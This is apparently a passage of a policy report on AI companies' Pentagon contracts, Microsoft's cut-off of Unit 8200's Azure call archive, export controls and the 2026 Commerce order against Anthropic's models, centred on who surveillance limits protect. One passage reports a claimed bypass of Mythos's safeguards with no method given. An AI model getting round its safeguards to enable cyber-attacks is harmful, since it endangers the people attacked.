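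No agreement between OpenAI and the NSA had become public by early December 2026, though one could be classified. Both sides have shown interest. Mulligan wrote in March that she would want to work with the agency "if the right safeguards were in place". Defense One's *NSA wants access to ‘all’ AI models, top official says* (2026) quoted the NSA's deputy director, Tim Kosiba, as saying in August, "We want access to all the models", and reported extensive talks with leading developers.

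OpenAI relies on technical controls as well as on the contract. It runs the models in the cloud, keeps what it calls "full discretion" over the safety systems around them, and has engineers with security clearances working alongside the military. It says this lets it verify independently that the Pentagon respects its limits. That is an advantage over Anthropic, which admitted that it had no such view of the Pentagon's deployments. But a filter can't enforce a rule about "U.S. persons" without identifying them, and a set of coordinates doesn't show whether someone is a U.S. person.

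The contract might also limit what OpenAI can block. If a filter stops a lawful request, OpenAI's discretion conflicts with "all lawful purposes", and the published text does not settle which prevails. In a January memo, Hegseth told the department to use models "free from usage policy constraints that may limit lawful military applications". Altman told employees in March that they "do not get to make operational decisions".

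*The Pentagon Asked OpenAI for Artificial Intelligence Designed to Rarely Say No* (Biddle, 2026) describes a version of the contract, released in a lawsuit, that called for a model with "minimal refusal rates". OpenAI says this was a Pentagon draft and that it had the words removed. A government lawyer confirmed that the document was the signed contract, then withdrew the confirmation within hours. Even a rejected draft would show what the Pentagon wanted. The February 27 amendment has a section headed "System Oversight" that might answer some of these questions, but the government blacked out all of it, according to *AI Giants Work Hand-in-Hand With the Pentagon, Contracts Reveal* (The Intercept, 2026).

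OpenAI once relied on its public usage policy for such limits. Until 2024, that policy banned "military and warfare" uses, which protected people in every country. OpenAI's 2025 Pentagon contract still required all uses to comply with its usage policies, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI’s Defense Department deal targets healthcare, data analysis, and cyber defense*. The 2026 text allows lawful uses with some exceptions, and the surveillance exception protects only Americans and permanent residents. OpenAI defends the change by arguing that other laboratories relied too heavily on usage policies and that technical controls protect better.

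### Google's softer promise and xAI's unknown one

In April 2026, Google signed its own agreement allowing classified work for "any lawful government purpose". The parties agree that the system "should not be used for" domestic mass surveillance or autonomous weapons "without appropriate human oversight and control". The agreement also "does not confer any right to control or veto lawful Government operational decision-making", as quoted in Transformer's *Google’s Pentagon deal blindsided its own AI researchers*. Google confirmed the deal, but these terms come from a report by The Information that Reuters could not verify.

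"Should not" is weaker than OpenAI's "shall not". It is also unclear whether the words about human oversight apply only to autonomous weapons or to the whole phrase. If they apply to the whole phrase, the text does not discourage domestic mass surveillance that has a human in charge. Google's spokesperson used the same construction in a public statement, so the wording does not look like a reporter's mistake.

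Google's text may protect more people than OpenAI's because it does not mention U.S. persons. If "domestic" means inside the United States, the text covers the student and the worker as well as the American in Ohio. But Google has little power to hold the Pentagon to it. Axios' *Congress stalls on military AI as Google and the Pentagon strike deal* reports that Google agreed to adjust its safety settings at the government's request. More than 580 employees had urged the company to refuse all classified work. One of their reasons was that Google cannot see what users ask its models on networks cut off from the internet, according to The Next Web's *Google signed the Pentagon’s classified AI deal*.

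Google used to have a limit that depended on neither American law nor the nationality of the person watched. In 2018, after about 4,000 employees protested against its analysis of drone video for the Pentagon, it published principles that ruled out surveillance technology violating "internationally accepted norms". The journalist in Nairobi could at least have appealed to that standard, but it might not have helped much, because on the American reading of the civil rights covenant, a great deal of foreign surveillance would not have violated any norm.

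Google removed the passage in February 2025, citing "a global competition taking place for AI leadership". Fourteen months later, its agreement with the Pentagon referred only to domestic surveillance. Google's spokesperson described this as a "private and public sector consensus", and it closely matches what OpenAI and Anthropic had asked for.

Much less is known about xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, which is now part of SpaceX. It won one of the four prototype contracts, each worth up to $200 million, that the Pentagon's AI office, CDAO (2025), announced in July 2025. It has since signed an agreement for classified networks. In May 2026 the Pentagon listed SpaceX among eight companies whose technology it would deploy for "lawful operational use". Altman, a competitor, predicted in March that at least one rival, which he assumed would be xAI, would in effect tell the government "We'll do whatever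 you want", but this was a guess. The papers released for xAI and Google have no oversight section like OpenAI's. That is only weak evidence that their contracts lack one, because in September The Intercept was still waiting for both companies' agreements on classified networks.

### The objection from Europe

From a European point of view, the additions of March 2 improved protection for too few people. Irion argues that where limits cover only domestic surveillance, everyone else becomes a legitimate target of AI-enabled mass surveillance. Privacy International objects that AI companies treat non-American users as "acceptable collateral". For example, a German student in Boston may use ChatGPT every day and still fall outside the additions that OpenAI negotiated.

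Irion doubts that contracts can solve the problem, and considers limits built into the models the only reliable deterrent, even though they would be bad for business. If European governments negotiated their own agreements with AI companies, they would only copy the American division between citizens and others. Irion wants binding international rules that oblige states to respect privacy when they use AI, with a national security exception confined to actual defence. In the meantime, the EU should insist that the United States protect EU citizens' data as it protects its own citizens'.

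That interim demand is still a citizenship rule, extended to an ally's citizens. It would help the student but not the journalist in Nairobi, whose government has less to bargain with. Only the international rules would protect the journalist, and the governments that do the spying would have to agree to them.

The EU's AI Act also leaves military and national security uses mostly unregulated, as the Centre for Future Generations' *Enforcement spotlight* (2026) points out. The Heinrich Böll Foundation considers Europeans more exposed than Americans, partly because their own political systems have hardly joined the debate about AI in conflict.

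The companies have given reasons for working with the Pentagon, but they have said much less about why the limits protect only Americans. OpenAI's *Bringing ChatGPT to GenAI.mil* (2026) argues that the people who defend the country should have the best tools and that AI can help democracies deter adversaries. OpenAI also says it hoped to calm the conflict between the Pentagon and the AI laboratories, and asked the Pentagon to offer every laboratory the same terms. When Altman explained the March additions, he spoke of protecting "the civil liberties of Americans". These reasons fit a company that sees foreign intelligence as a legitimate part of defence, but they do not explain why the student and the worker, who are in the United States, should have less protection than a citizen.

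### Bills in Congress

Congress could replace these promises with law, but it had not done so by early December. The Fourth Amendment Is Not For Sale Act would stop federal agencies, including the Pentagon, from buying certain sensitive data that they would otherwise need a warrant to obtain. The House passed it in 2024 with bipartisan support, but the Senate never took it up. A similar bill, the Government Surveillance Reform Act, is pending.

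These bills concern how agencies get data, whether or not they then use AI. A ban tied to the need for a warrant protects whoever the warrant rules protect. It would help the American in Ohio, the student in Boston and probably the worker in Texas, though *Verdugo-Urquidez* left doubt about people in the country illegally. It would cover more people than OpenAI's clause does. Like the Supreme Court's 1990 ruling on foreigners abroad, it would leave the journalist unprotected, because an American agency needs no warrant for a Kenyan's phone records in Kenya.

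Advocates have also tried to put rules for military AI into the annual defence bill. The proposals that Axios described in April were about testing systems before deployment, disclosing companies' dealings with the Pentagon, and giving human operators at least five seconds to consider a decision by an AI weapon. None of them would limit surveillance directly. The Just Security article goes further and proposes making agencies demonstrate that their rules on storing, masking and searching data still work when a language model reads the data. Those rules protect Americans, so even with this reform the model could still read the Kenyan journalist's messages.

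## Microsoft and Israel's Unit 8200: a universal rule applied to a foreign customer

In September 2025 Microsoft cut off part of the Israeli military from some of its cloud services because of how the military was monitoring Palestinians. Microsoft relied on a rule that protects "civilians". As a group, Palestinians in Gaza and the West Bank are citizens of neither the United States, Microsoft's home country, nor Israel, the customer, so a clause like OpenAI's on "U.S. persons and nationals" would not have covered them, and neither would a rule protecting Israeli citizens. A ban on "domestic surveillance" would have led to a dispute over whether occupied territory counts as domestic.

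### The phone call archive

On August 6, 2025, The Guardian and two Israeli outlets, +972 Magazine and Local Call, reported that Unit 8200, roughly Israel's equivalent of the NSA, was keeping recordings of millions of Palestinians' phone calls on Azure, Microsoft's cloud platform. The reporters spoke to 11 Microsoft and Israeli intelligence sources and obtained internal Microsoft documents, according to +972 Magazine's *Microsoft storing Israeli intelligence trove used to attack Palestinians*.

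Yossi Sariel, then the unit's commander, met Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, in late 2021. After the meeting, engineers from both sides built a separate area for the unit within Azure. The unit's own servers could hold the calls of tens of thousands of people it considered suspects, and Azure added room for everyone else's. Sources said the goal was to store "a million calls an hour", and an officer who had served under Sariel described the approach as "tracking everyone, all the time".

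Unit 8200 recorded calls first and could decide later whose to play back, whereas Section 702 at least requires somebody to choose each target. Several sources said this had saved Israeli lives by catching people planning attacks. But an officer who had recently served in the West Bank said that when the army lacked a good reason to arrest someone, the archive was "where they find the excuse". Three intelligence sources said the unit had also used the archive to plan lethal airstrikes in Gaza.

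The leaked documents suggest that the Israeli military had 11,500 terabytes of data on Microsoft's servers in the Netherlands by July 2025, equivalent to about 200 million hours of audio. But dozens of army units were buying Azure services, and the documents do not show how much of the data belonged to Unit 8200. Sources later put the call archive at up to 8,000 terabytes, according to *Microsoft blocks Israel’s use of its technology in mass surveillance of Palestinians*, the Irish Examiner's reprint of The Guardian's follow-up. At the same rate, that would be roughly 140 million hours.

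### One customer, two reviews

Microsoft (2025) announced in May that it had reviewed its work for the Israeli military and found no evidence that the defence ministry had broken Microsoft's terms or used its technology to harm people in Gaza. For that review, it had interviewed dozens of employees and hired an outside firm. After the August report, it ordered a second review from the law firm Covington & Burling.

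Microsoft's president, Brad Smith, gave employees the first results on September 25 in *Update on ongoing Microsoft review*. The review found evidence supporting "elements of The Guardian's reporting", including information about the ministry's storage in the Netherlands and its use of AI services. Microsoft had therefore disabled "specified" ministry subscriptions, including particular cloud storage and AI services. Smith did not name the services or the unit that lost them, but sources told The Guardian that it was Unit 8200. The Israeli military's denial in August that Microsoft worked with it on storing or processing data is hard to reconcile with the review's findings.

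The ministry still buys Microsoft software, cloud services and AI services such as translation, and Smith said the decision did not affect the company's cybersecurity work for Israel. Investor Advocates for Social Justice's *Ineffective, Inadequate, and Improper* (2026), a statement by shareholders critical of Microsoft, refers to at least 635 active subscriptions with the Israeli military.

### "Mass surveillance of civilians"

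Smith cited the principle that "we do not provide technology to facilitate mass surveillance of civilians". He said Microsoft had applied it "in every country around the world" and had insisted on it for more than two decades.

Nationality and location do not affect who counts as a civilian, so the principle covers all five people, from the American in Ohio to the journalist in Nairobi. But it protects them only from "mass" surveillance, a term Smith did not define. If an agency reads only the journalist's messages, the principle does not obviously apply. It is also unclear whether Unit 8200's older collection, which held the calls of tens of thousands of "suspects", would have violated it.

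Smith said Microsoft's standard terms prohibit mass surveillance, but as of August 2026 the company's Acceptable Use Policy did not contain that phrase. The policy bars customers from breaking the law and from using a service "to violate the rights of others". The second provision probably best fits an archive of phone calls. To apply it, Microsoft would have to judge for itself that the surveillance violated Palestinians' rights, because the Israeli military says it complies with international law.

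Microsoft's separate code of conduct for AI services is more specific. The April 2025 version forbids "persistent tracking of the individual" through personal data without that individual's valid consent. The ban protects even one person, much like Anthropic's public policy, and makes no exception for foreigners. But the code applies only to AI services, so it would cover software that analyses the calls but not the storage that holds them.

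Other parts of the same code depend on who the customer is. The code bars state and local police in the United States from using the AI services for facial recognition, but this ban does not mention federal agencies or foreign police. Government bodies may lawfully infer sensitive facts about people, such as their religion, if they are subject to court oversight in a country with "a fair and independent judiciary". Microsoft did not limit its ban on tracking to certain countries in the same way, although it could have.

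### What Microsoft could see

Journalists found the breach, and Smith thanked The Guardian for its reporting. He explained that some of the paper's sources had information Microsoft "could not access in light of our customer privacy commitments". Microsoft and Covington examined Microsoft's own records, such as financial statements, internal documents and emails, and did not open the ministry's files. These records can show how much storage a customer uses and in which country, but a storage bill looks much the same whether the files contain payroll data or intercepted calls.

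Microsoft said in May that it cannot see software running on a customer's own servers, or the Israeli ministry's government cloud, which other companies provide. On Azure, Smith said, the obstacle is Microsoft's promise not to search customers' files. The promise is valuable because a provider that searched files for evidence of surveillance would itself be monitoring its customers, including hospitals and newspapers. But it also means Microsoft can hardly detect stored intercepted calls unless somebody tells it about them.

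Microsoft can check its AI services more freely, because its terms allow automated systems to look for violations there. These systems might flag a customer that asks a model to track someone, but they would be much less useful against an officer who plays back a stored call.

Critics reply that Microsoft did not need to open any files to work out what they contained. The documents suggest its engineers understood that the data would include raw intelligence and audio, according to a passage of The Guardian's report quoted by Hasnain, in *‘A million calls an hour’*. An intelligence source told +972 Magazine that Unit 8200 had told the company it was running out of server space for audio files, and that "you don't have to be a genius to figure it out". Business & Human Rights Resource Centre's *Media response* quotes Microsoft as saying it had "no information" about the kind of data the military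 planned to store. The company also denied that its leaders knew about the project and said Nadella had attended only ten minutes of the 2021 meeting.

Both accounts could be true if staff in Israel knew and headquarters did not. *Microsoft to tighten human rights measures after inquiry* (Davies and Abraham, 2026) reports that senior people at Microsoft worried about this. Several employees who managed projects with Unit 8200 had served in it or were still reservists. The inquiry looked at how some staff in Tel Aviv felt torn between the company and the military after the Hamas-led attacks of October 7, 2023. In May 2026, Microsoft said the head of its Israeli business would leave. Local media linked the departure to breaches of the company's code of ethics.

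The shareholders say other employees had been warning of these risks since 2024, and that in 2025 Microsoft fired four who had joined protests over the war in Gaza. They argue that the firings discourage people from reporting abuses, a serious problem for a company that relies on such reports to learn of them. Microsoft has since created a way for employees to anonymously report concerns about how its technology is used.

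### Where the calls went

Unit 8200 appears to have moved the archive out of the Netherlands in early August, within days of the first report and before Microsoft disabled the services. Intelligence sources told The Guardian that the unit planned to put it on Amazon's cloud. Neither Amazon nor the Israeli military responded to the paper's questions.

An Israeli security official told the Associated Press that the cut-off had done "no damage to the operational capabilities" of the military. The official had an obvious reason to play down the effect, but no public evidence shows that Unit 8200 deleted the calls or stopped recording. Microsoft declined to explain how it would stop the military from moving the work to one of its many other Azure subscriptions, according to the AP report in SecurityWeek. The decision ended Microsoft's part in storing the archive, but for Palestinians whose calls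 are in it, the only change may have been who stores them.

The EFF nevertheless called the decision a positive step and urged Google and Amazon to follow. Amazon had not acknowledged the EFF's earlier request for information. A customer cut off by one cloud provider can switch to another unless rival providers adopt and enforce a similar rule.

The location of the servers offered a different kind of protection. In 2022 Israel's Justice Ministry warned that French and German laws on human rights in supply chains could lead to orders restricting cloud services to Israel, and that the Netherlands was preparing a similar law. Unit 8200 went ahead anyway. Anadolu's *Rights groups accuse Microsoft of facilitating Israeli ‘apartheid’ via military permit app* reports that on December 7, 2026, two advocacy groups, The Rights Forum and Eko, asked the Dutch data protection authority to investigate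 Microsoft over another Israeli system, an app that Palestinians must use to request permits to work, get medical care, pray or visit family. The groups say internal records from a whistleblower show that Microsoft servers in the Netherlands handle the app's core monitoring functions. Like the reasoning in *Wieder*, their complaint depends on where the data is, not on the nationality of the people it describes. A customer can escape such a rule by moving the data, as Unit 8200 apparently did.

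### The final report and its critics

On May 7, 2026, the EFF, Amnesty International and other groups asked Microsoft to publish its investigation's findings. Microsoft closed the matter on June 4 with a five-page *Summary of 2025 External Investigation and Follow Up*, stating that the factual findings "remain the same" as in September. The company promised stricter checks before it signs national security contracts, periodic reviews when a project or political situation changes, and better training, but it set no deadlines for most of these measures.

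The shareholders object that the summary explains neither the method nor the specific findings. They slightly overstate the problem with the method, since the summary says investigators used business data and did not examine customer content. Their objection about the findings is stronger, because the summary does not address whether the military used the calls to choose targets in Gaza, although Microsoft may be unable to answer that without opening the files. A proposal asking Microsoft to assess how well it detects such misuse won over 26 percent of the vote in 2025, and shareholders were due to vote on a similar one on December 8, 2026.

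The case is good evidence that an American company will sometimes enforce a limit against an allied government to protect people with no tie to the United States. It is weaker evidence that Microsoft applies the limit "in every country", because the archive had been growing on its servers since about 2022 and the company acted only after a press investigation and under pressure from employees and investors. The shareholders also point out that Microsoft's cloud customers have included Landasoft, a Chinese surveillance firm linked to the persecution of Uyghurs. Human Rights Watch's *Microsoft should avoid contributing to rights abuses* (2025) judges the company by the United Nations principles on business and human rights, which Microsoft endorses and which apply whether or not a customer's abuses have been exposed.

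### American customers

"Every country" includes the United States, where Microsoft also sells cloud services to intelligence agencies. By early December 2026, Microsoft had not announced any investigation or restriction of the NSA or the CIA under its rule on mass surveillance. That proves little, since the Israeli archive also stayed hidden until reporters learned of it from sources and documents. The NSA could argue that Section 702 is not mass surveillance, but that would be harder to argue for agencies that buy the location histories of millions of people.

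The nearest public test of Microsoft's rule concerns ICE. According to leaked files obtained by The Guardian, the agency more than tripled its data on Azure in the six months to January 2026, to almost 1,400 terabytes, and appeared to be using AI products to search and analyse it. In response, Microsoft cited its rule and said it did "not believe ICE is engaged in such activity", as Singh (2026) reported for Reuters. It also called on Congress, the executive branch and the courts to draw "clear legal lines" for law enforcement's use of new technology.

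Microsoft had hired a law firm to investigate Israel's defence ministry, but for ICE it only stated what it believed. The evidence against ICE was thinner, which may justify the difference. In a passage quoted by longform.social, the Guardian acknowledged that the files did not show whether ICE used Azure to store surveillance data or for other work, such as running detention centres or deportation flights. But if Microsoft keeps its promise not to look at customers' content, its belief about ICE must rest on much the same kind of evidence as its mistaken conclusion about Israel in May 2025.

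Microsoft's account of its contracts has also changed. In December 2025 it reportedly said it had none that "support immigration enforcement". A month later it confirmed contracts with ICE and the Department of Homeland Security, but said it had no AI services contracts "tied specifically to enforcement activities", according to Windows Central's *Microsoft Azure data usage by ICE triples*. PC Gamer's *Microsoft's ties with ICE come under fire* reports that No Azure for Apartheid, the workers' group that led the protests over Israel, has asked Microsoft to end its work for ICE.

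As one of the June 2026 reforms, Microsoft is reviewing how it oversees employees who hold government security clearances, but only in "relevant non-U.S. markets". The limit may simply reflect that the inquiry found trouble at a foreign subsidiary. But an engineer with an American clearance may be just as unable to tell a manager what the NSA is storing.

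## Export controls: protecting the seller's country or the people watched abroad

Microsoft itself decided whether its Israeli customer had gone too far. Under export controls, the government of the seller's country decides, usually before the sale. It may refuse because the buyer would use the product against people in the buyer's own country or against the seller's country. But officials who think only about their own country have no reason to consider the journalist in Nairobi. Under EU export law, officials consider the people a buyer might watch, while American controls on AI mostly protect the United States.

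### The EU rule on cyber-surveillance

Regulation 2021/821 (European Union, 2021) covers "dual-use" products, which have both civilian and military uses, and has a separate category for cyber-surveillance items. Mondaq's *European Commission issues guidelines for cybersurveillance exporters* quotes the start of the category's definition, which covers items "specially designed to enable the covert surveillance of natural persons". The rest refers to monitoring, extracting, collecting or analysing data from information and telecommunication systems. "Natural persons" means human beings, so the definition applies whatever their nationality or location.

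Some of these items, such as equipment for intercepting mobile phones, are on the EU's control list, and companies ordinarily need a licence to export them from the EU. Article 5 can extend this requirement to unlisted items that may be intended for use in "internal repression" or in serious violations of human rights and the laws of war. SIPRI, a Stockholm institute that studies the arms trade, notes that the EU's older rules for unlisted items concerned weapons of mass destruction, military use in countries under an arms embargo, and parts for illegally exported weapons. In 2021 the EU added a rule covering the harm a buyer might do with surveillance.

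Suppose a French company wants to sell phone-tracking software to a Kenyan ministry that plans to find and jail reporters. The planned repression of Kenyans is enough to trigger Article 5, even if no European is in danger. "Internal repression" suggests the buyer's own territory, but the wording on serious violations isn't limited to a place, so it could also cover a ministry that hunts exiles abroad.

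Article 5 has two large gaps. It covers only exports from the EU, so it does not protect an American in Berlin if German police buy surveillance software in Paris. It is also unclear whether surveillance alone is serious enough for Article 5 to apply. If a ministry reads a journalist's messages but never arrests anyone, the exporter could argue that the ministry has neither repressed anybody nor seriously violated human rights.

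A national authority can tell an exporter that it needs a licence if the item "may be" intended for one of the forbidden uses. Even if the authority says nothing, the exporter must investigate its customer and notify the authority if it becomes aware that the customer intends such a use. The authority then decides whether to require a licence. The authority can therefore act on weaker evidence than would oblige the exporter to notify it, although the exporter usually knows the customer better.

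Exporters waited three years for an explanation of these duties. The Council of the European Union's *Guidelines on the export of cyber-surveillance items under Article 5* (2024) defines "aware" as having positive knowledge of the planned misuse. Knowing that misuse is possible is not enough, but a company must take steps to find out whether it is planned and can't protect itself by staying ignorant. According to European Sources Online's *Dual-Use Goods*, the European Commission issued the guidelines as a recommendation, which is not binding under EU law.

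For AI, the definition of cyber-surveillance items limits the controls more than the awareness test does. The guidelines exclude cameras that film public spaces, because the cameras do not take data from an information or telecommunication system. Facial recognition software that searches stored video can qualify, but only if its makers specially designed it for covert surveillance. Products for billing, marketing and network security are also generally excluded, according to Akin Gump's *Guidelines on the Export of Cyber-surveillance Items Under Article 5*. A general-purpose language model can summarize a million intercepted messages, but its makers did not specially design it for that purpose. The regulation therefore covers much of the equipment that collects communications, but probably not the models that analyse them.

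### American controls that consider human rights

Akin Gump, an American law firm, calls this one of the few areas where the EU controls products that the United States does not. But American law can protect people abroad in other ways. The Export Administration Regulations, the Commerce Department's rules for dual-use products, require a licence to send police equipment such as voice-print analysers and polygraphs to many countries. Officials generally approve these exports unless the destination is in civil disorder or the buyer might use the equipment to abuse human rights. In October 2020 the department told its officials to consider human rights in nearly all other licence applications.

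The department also keeps an Entity List of foreign organizations that nobody may supply with American technology without a licence. In October 2019 it listed 28 Chinese organizations, including police bodies in Xinjiang, the camera maker Hikvision and the facial recognition company SenseTime. It cited their part in the repression, mass detention and high-tech surveillance of Uyghurs and other Muslim minorities. The victims were people in China, and the department did not have to show that any American was at risk. It added NSO Group, an Israeli spyware company, to the list in 2021. In 2023 it amended the regulations to confirm that protecting human rights anywhere in the world can justify a listing.

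These rules come closer to protecting everyone than anything in the Pentagon's AI contracts. But officials apply them to one buyer at a time, after learning of the abuse. An American company barred from supplying the police in Xinjiang can sell the same software to an unlisted police force elsewhere, if the software itself needs no licence.

### Chips, model weights and American security

The rules on AI chips serve a different purpose. Under the current version, which took effect on November 19, 2026, exporters need a licence to send advanced chips to China and other countries under an American arms embargo, and to two further groups of countries. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) explains that the new rule adds Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Brazil and Thailand. The government added them because chips sent there might end up elsewhere,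 not because of how the Brazilian or Thai police behave.

The new rule also covers people who use chips without importing them. A company needs a licence if it knows its chips will go into a data centre, anywhere in the world, that provides "significant" computing power to firms headquartered in an embargoed country or Macau. The threshold is equivalent to roughly 760 Nvidia H200 chips. The Bureau of Industry and Security, the Commerce Department office that runs export controls, says in *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026) that the purpose is to prevent uses that "threaten U.S. national security".

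Under the chip controls, the nationality of companies matters, but not that of the people being watched. In May, the US Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) confirmed that a subsidiary of a Chinese firm needs the same licence wherever it operates (Crowell & Moring, *BIS Confirms Advanced Chip License Requirements Extend to D:5 and Macau-Headquartered Entities*, 2026). A Chinese-owned phone company in Nairobi is therefore subject to the controls, while a Kenyan ministry is not, because Kenya belongs to none of the restricted groups. The ministry could buy the chips to monitor Kenyan journalists, and the chip rules would not require any US official to review the purchase.

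The conditions for selling to China itself also mainly protect American interests. Under the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026), officials now decide case by case whether to license the H200 and similar chips, instead of presuming refusal. The exporter must certify that American customers will not wait longer for their chips. Shipments to China and Macau may not exceed half of what the exporter ships for use in the United States, an independent American laboratory must test the chips, and the Chinese customer must keep out unauthorized remote users. The exporter doesn't have to certify anything about the people the customer might watch. Officials can still weigh human rights, and the Entity List still applies, but a Chinese company that is not on the list could meet every condition and then use the chips to analyse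 street camera footage.

There is currently no general export control on AI models. In January 2025 the Biden administration created one for certain model weights, which are the numbers a model learns in training. Anyone who has the weights and enough computing power can run a copy of the model. The Trump administration announced in May 2025 that it would not enforce the rule, and formally removed the control in November 2026. Such a control is useful only while the developer keeps the weights private, since, as Khawam (2026) points out in *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models*, developers lose control of a model once they publish its weights.

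### Exports that never leave the country

Under American law, a company can export technology without sending anything abroad. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* quotes the "deemed export" rule, which treats releasing controlled technology or source code in the United States to a foreign person as an export to that person's "most recent country of citizenship or permanent residency". An engineer in Boston who shows controlled source code to a German student has exported it to Germany. A colleague with a green card may read the same code without a licence.

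The deemed-export rule applies according to who receives a technology, regardless of who might be its targets. Suppose an American company has code for tracking migrants' phones. It may share the code with its American employees, who can use it to follow an undocumented worker in Texas without triggering the rule. If a foreign student wants to study the same code to find out how the worker could avoid tracking, the company may need a licence to share it. The government controls who learns about surveillance technology because it is concerned that foreigners could pass what they learn to their own countries, but the rule does not limit what Americans do with the technology.

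### The June 2026 order against Anthropic

*The Many Open Questions* (Conner, 2026), published in *Lawfare* in October, described the Trump administration's control over new AI models as a de facto licensing system. The administration had shown its power on June 12, when the Commerce Department ordered Anthropic to stop giving foreigners access to Fable 5 and Mythos 5. *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* (Rozenshtein, 2026) reported that this was the first time the government had used export controls to restrict access to an AI model.

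The order covered destinations as well as foreign nationals. News Times' *Lutnick’s letter to Anthropic warned of curbs on top AI models* (2026) quotes Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick as requiring a licence for exports "to any destination worldwide or to any 'foreign person' wherever located". On this wording, the American in Berlin needed a licence too. Anthropic described the order only as a ban on foreign nationals, which would have left the American free to use the models.

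| | Foreign tie | Did Anthropic need a licence to give this person access? |
|---|---|---|
| American in Ohio | None | No |
| American living in Berlin | Place | Yes |
| German student in Boston | Nationality | Yes |
| Undocumented worker in Texas | Nationality | Yes |
| Kenyan journalist in Nairobi | Nationality and place | Yes |

The table is based on the department's assumption that using a model online counts as receiving an export. The pattern is the reverse of Section 702's ban on targeting, which protects anyone who is either American or in the United States. Being either foreign or abroad was enough to exclude a person from the models.

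The order had two legal bases. The Export Control Reform Act of 2018 lets the department set interim controls on emerging technologies that are essential to national security. The regulations also let it privately inform a company that it needs a licence if there is an unacceptable risk that a product will reach military intelligence agencies in certain countries, such as China and Russia. Mayer Brown thinks the models' reported abilities gave the department some factual basis for fearing this, although the order applied to every country, not just those. Harvard Law Review adds that Lutnick did not explain which military intelligence uses the models made possible.

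Officials feared hacking. One told Axios' *Scoop* (2026) that another company claimed to have bypassed the safeguards on Mythos, and that Anthropic would not pause the release when the administration asked. David Sacks, the White House's former AI lead, described it as a bypass of Fable and said it enabled the "operability of a cyber weapon". Another senior official blamed Anthropic's "recklessness" in dealing with the problem, according to *Trump admin says Anthropic's 'recklessness' triggered export controls on latest AI models* (Lawrence, 2026).

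Anthropic replied that the demonstration it reviewed had found only a few minor flaws, which were already known and which other public models could also find. The two sides disagreed about how much the bypass could do, and neither published enough for an outsider to decide. But both were discussing attacks on computer systems. A hacking tool can help a government spy on people, so the order might have protected the journalist from a foreign agency that wanted to use Mythos to break into phones. That protection would have been a side effect, and the order did not keep out American agencies.

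On June 26 the department partly retreated, exempting a list of trusted organizations, their foreign employees and Anthropic's own foreign staff from the licence requirement for Mythos 5, according to Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026). If the German student had worked for one of those organizations, the student could have used Mythos, while most Americans still could not because Anthropic had switched it off for everyone. Access now depended more on whether the employer was approved than on nationality. Chatham House's *The US government’s latest U-turn on Anthropic’s Mythos sends mixed signals* (2026) points out that the original ban had also shut out cyber defenders in partner countries, whom the United States presumably wanted to have the best tools. The department lifted the remaining controls on June 30, and Xinhua's *Anthropic says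 U.S. government lifts export controls on its powerful AI models* (2026) quoted the company as promising to begin restoring access the next day.

### Is using a model an export?

The department may not have had the power to issue the order. Its own export office said in three advisory opinions between 2009 and 2014 that using software remotely is not an export if the user receives neither the technology nor the source code. Someone who asks Fable a question receives an answer and never sees the weights. Harvard Law Review therefore considers it a "considerable stretch" to treat access as a release of the model. If access is not a release, the department had no authority over the student in Boston.

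The government's best answer concerns distillation, in which a rival asks a model huge numbers of questions and trains its own model on the replies, gaining much of what makes the original valuable. But the deemed-export rule exempts finished programs, even though people can, with difficulty, reconstruct source code from them. Rozenshtein suggests another argument, that a model's answers might themselves count as controlled technology if they contain information necessary to build a cyberweapon. That argument fits the harm better, though it supports blocking dangerous answers more easily than blocking every foreigner. A customer with employees in Canada sued on June 23 to overturn the order, a week before the department lifted it.

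Whether remote use counts as an export also matters for people under surveillance. A ministry in Nairobi can use a model online to analyse intercepted messages, without importing it. If remote use is not an export, the US government could not stop this with its ordinary licensing rules, even if it wanted to protect Kenyans. In January 2026 the House passed the Remote Access Security Act, which would give the Commerce Department power over remote use of controlled technology. The department could use that power to protect the United States or people watched abroad, depending on what it chose to control.

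### Licensing without published criteria

After June, other developers had a strong reason to ask the government before releasing a model. OpenAI limited the launch of GPT-5.6 to a small group of partners at the government's request and released it widely only after the administration approved, according to the Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System*. A June 2 executive order had created a voluntary framework and expressly disclaimed any licensing requirement. But Jeffrey Kessler, who heads the export control office, told Congress that companies now knew the office had "tools at our disposal" if they did not follow the framework, S&P Global (2026) reported. Kessler also said other departments had not reviewed the order to Anthropic, because such letters do not require a review.

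The administration finalized the framework in August but has not published it. The Center for American Progress, a think tank close to the Democrats, accepts that a government may sometimes need to block a dangerous model, and that the order against Anthropic may even have been legitimate. It objects to giving a president this power without public rules or judges to check it. At the hearing, Gregory Meeks, a Democrat, criticized policy made through private letters, and Keith Self, a Republican, asked whether Congress should examine the office's policies before paying for more enforcement. Kessler replied that more regulation does not necessarily bring more national security.

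Conner says it is still an open question which models the framework covers and whether it stops companies from sharing models with other governments. The answer to the second question could affect the journalist in Nairobi. If the framework does restrict foreign governments' access, officials might consider how a government treats its critics before approving it, or only whether that government is an American ally, and outsiders can't check which.

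### What the EU AI Act leaves out

The EU's AI Act bans some kinds of surveillance, including the use of AI to build facial recognition databases by indiscriminately scraping images from the internet or security cameras. Police may use live facial recognition in public places only for a few purposes, such as finding a missing person. These rules are territorial. Under Article 2, the Act applies to companies that supply AI systems in the Union, organizations that use them there, and foreign companies when somebody uses their systems' results there. It also covers affected people who are "located in the Union". The Act therefore protects an American in Berlin as it would a German, while a German student who moves to Boston loses its protection.

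Article 2 does not mention exports. The bans in Article 5 generally cover placing a system "on the market", putting it "into service" and using it, and the Act's definitions limit the first two to the Union. So a French company may write image-scraping software and sell it to the ministry in Nairobi. If the company ran the software in Paris for the ministry, it would break the ban, because the use would take place in the Union. Live facial recognition can legally be sold even inside the Union, since the Act bans only certain uses of it by law enforcement.

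In June 2023 the European Parliament voted to extend the AI Act's bans to European companies that sell the banned systems abroad, but the compromise with the member states in December left this out. Amnesty International called the result a dangerous double standard, because companies could profit from technology that the EU considers too harmful for its own people.

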